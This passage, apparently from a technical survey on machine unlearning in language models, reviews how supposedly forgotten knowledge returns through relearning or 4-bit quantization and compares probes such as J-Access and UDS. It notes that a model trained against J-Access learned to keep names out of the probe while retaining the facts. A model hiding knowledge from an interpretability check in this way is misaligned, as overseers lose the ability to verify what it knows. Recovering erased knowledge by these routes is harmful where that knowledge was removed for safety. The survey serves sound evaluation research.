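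Other methods gave more selective results. At the high learning rate, accuracy after RMU and relearning was 45.5% on the forget set and 56.8% on the retain set, or 58% and 87% of the model's original scores. This looks more like a targeted loss, but without a retrained model we can't tell whether a model that never saw the documents would score above or below 45.5%.

Xu and colleagues came closest to lasting, targeted forgetting with a method that updates only the most influential weights. In one run, it lowered Yi-6B's accuracy to 27.8% on the forget set and 51.4% on the retain set. Relearning on unrelated data raised these to only 31.5% and 53.5%. They call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the word "seemingly" is justified because the relearning was a weak test. The fully reversible Yi-6B model recovered to only 39% with 60% of the full amount of unrelated data, so a short relearning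 run can make recoverable knowledge look lost.

Xu and colleagues conclude that durable erasure needs substantial changes in the hidden states. A model retrained without the forgotten facts is a counterexample, at least on TOFU. It barely gained from relearning in tests by Chen and colleagues, yet its hidden states on most other subjects should be much like the original model's. Yong and colleagues accordingly recommend asking whether unlearning changes a model the way retraining would. Matching retraining is a better goal than making the change as large as possible.

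### Forecasting what will return

J-Access, the measure by Song and colleagues, comes closer to testing for the facts themselves. It uses the Jacobian lens to look for a forgotten author's name in the middle-to-late layers when the model doesn't give that name. If $A$ is the share of such questions where the lens finds it, the score is

$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{retrained}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{retrained}}}$$

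If the name appeared for 60% of questions in the original model, 10% in the retrained model and 45% in the unlearned model, the score would be 0.7. The median score over 398 unlearned models was 0.69.

Song and colleagues then fine-tuned some of these models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the others. They gave the retrained model the same fine-tuning and subtracted its gains from theirs. Models with higher J-Access regained more answers (rank correlation 0.35) and needed fewer training steps to recover (−0.70). The correlation with regained answers was 0.45 when they compared only models unlearned with the same method. It rose to 0.71 when they also counted words from the answers, not just names.

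But among models that had passed TOFU's standard test of forgetting, the correlation was only 0.18. So J-Access is least informative about the models a developer would be most likely to release. It also does no better than chance at predicting which facts will return. The probability the model gave to the answer before relearning was a slightly better predictor (0.582, where guessing scores 0.5). Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning disables a retrieval route that many facts share, so training on a few authors restores it for the rest. That would also explain why Deeb and Roger could recover facts by training on unrelated ones.

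The next table compares J-Access with the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), where 1 means complete erasure.

| Model | J-Access | UDS | Held-out answers regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, high UDS | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| Gradient difference, low UDS | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |
| RMU, high UDS | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.0% |
| RMU, low UDS | 0.59 | 0.17 | 69.5% |
| IdkDPO | 0.15 | 0.81 | 2.0% |
| Trained without a J-Access penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
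| Trained with the strongest penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |

The two gradient-difference rows are the best evidence that more thorough erasure lasts longer. General damage can't easily explain the difference between them, because the model with the high UDS also had better general ability (0.56 against 0.44). Song and colleagues don't report general ability for the RMU models, so the one that regained nothing may have been too damaged to answer.

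The last two rows show why they advise against training on J-Access. UDS stayed about the same under the penalty, so the model had apparently learned to keep names out of the lens's output without losing the facts. J-Access is useful as a check only if training has not targeted it.

### Does it matter which weights change?

Researchers had earlier proposed that unlearning lasts longer the further it moves a model's weights from their original values. Chen and colleagues tested this on 30 models and found only a weak relationship. The rank correlation between distance moved and the amount of knowledge that returned was −0.36, and it weakened to −0.10 when they left out models made with their own method.

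Their alternative score asks whether the changes fall on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. For a weight $W_{ij}$ that multiplies input $j$, the importance for forgetting is

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{\text{forget}}}{x_j^{\text{retain}}}$$

where $x_j$ is the typical size of that input on each kind of text. The importance for retaining uses the inverse ratio. The score is high if the weight changes line up with the first kind of importance and not with the second.

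Unlearning should last through later training on other subjects if it changes weights that are active only on the forgotten subject. The gradient for a weight $W_{ij}$ is proportional to its input, so fine-tuning can hardly move a weight whose input is near zero on the training text. The changes are less protected if the later training includes the forgotten material.

The new score had a correlation of −0.78 with the amount of knowledge that returned, but it mainly separates highly selective edits from ordinary fine-tuning. A higher score should mean less recovery. Among gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU, however, RMU had the highest average score in both model sizes, yet the most knowledge returned after it. The score also combines all the layers, so it shows that the choice of weights matters but not which layers they should be in.

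Chen and colleagues also used this principle to build an unlearning method that sets the selected weights to zero. In its strongest form on the 1-billion-parameter model, extraction strength reached only 0.104 after training on both retained and forgotten authors. But general ability was 0.384 before relearning, compared with 0.596 for the retrained model, so some of this durability may again come from damage to the model.

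### Compression

Developers often compress a model by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. With $N$ bits, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write the rounding as

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8, and unlearning changes another weight from 0.312 to 0.309. With 4 bits, the step $\Delta$ is 0.1 and both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, the step is 0.00625, and the two values round to 0.3125 and 0.30625. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that if rounding erases the change in enough weights, the compressed unlearned model is nearly the same as the compressed original.

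In tests on the MUSE news articles and Harry Potter books, gradient ascent and NPO with retain losses left models with an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After 4-bit quantization, the average rose to 83%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. Unlearning typically uses learning rates of 0.00001 or less, about a thirtieth of the peak rate in Llama-3-8B's original training, and the retain loss keeps the weights even closer to their original values.

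Unlike fine-tuning, rounding gives the model no new information about the forget set, so it fits Feng and colleagues' recommendation that a test should add as little information as possible.

On this account, spreading an edit over more layers could make it less durable. If the total squared change stays the same, spreading it over eight times as many weights makes each change about 2.8 times smaller and more likely to be lost when the weights are rounded. This is consistent with the results for KUDA, which changes only four MLPs. Fang and colleagues found that its forgetting largely survived 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, with some loss of general ability at 4 bits. But TULIP's forgetting weakened at 4 bits, and Kim and colleagues suspected that its updates were too localized. Nobody seems to have varied the number of edited layers while keeping the size of the edit fixed.

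Newer methods don't always fail this test. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantization raised the score on questions about the news articles by 9.4 points to 28.8, still below MUSE's retrained model, which scored roughly 33. Quantization lowered the score on the Harry Potter books.

Relearning can still undo unlearning that survives compression. When Xu and colleagues quantized a Yi-6B model that had collapsed after 100 unlearning requests, its accuracy on the forget set stayed at 0% because its weights had changed too much for rounding to undo. Relearning brought accuracy back to 78%.
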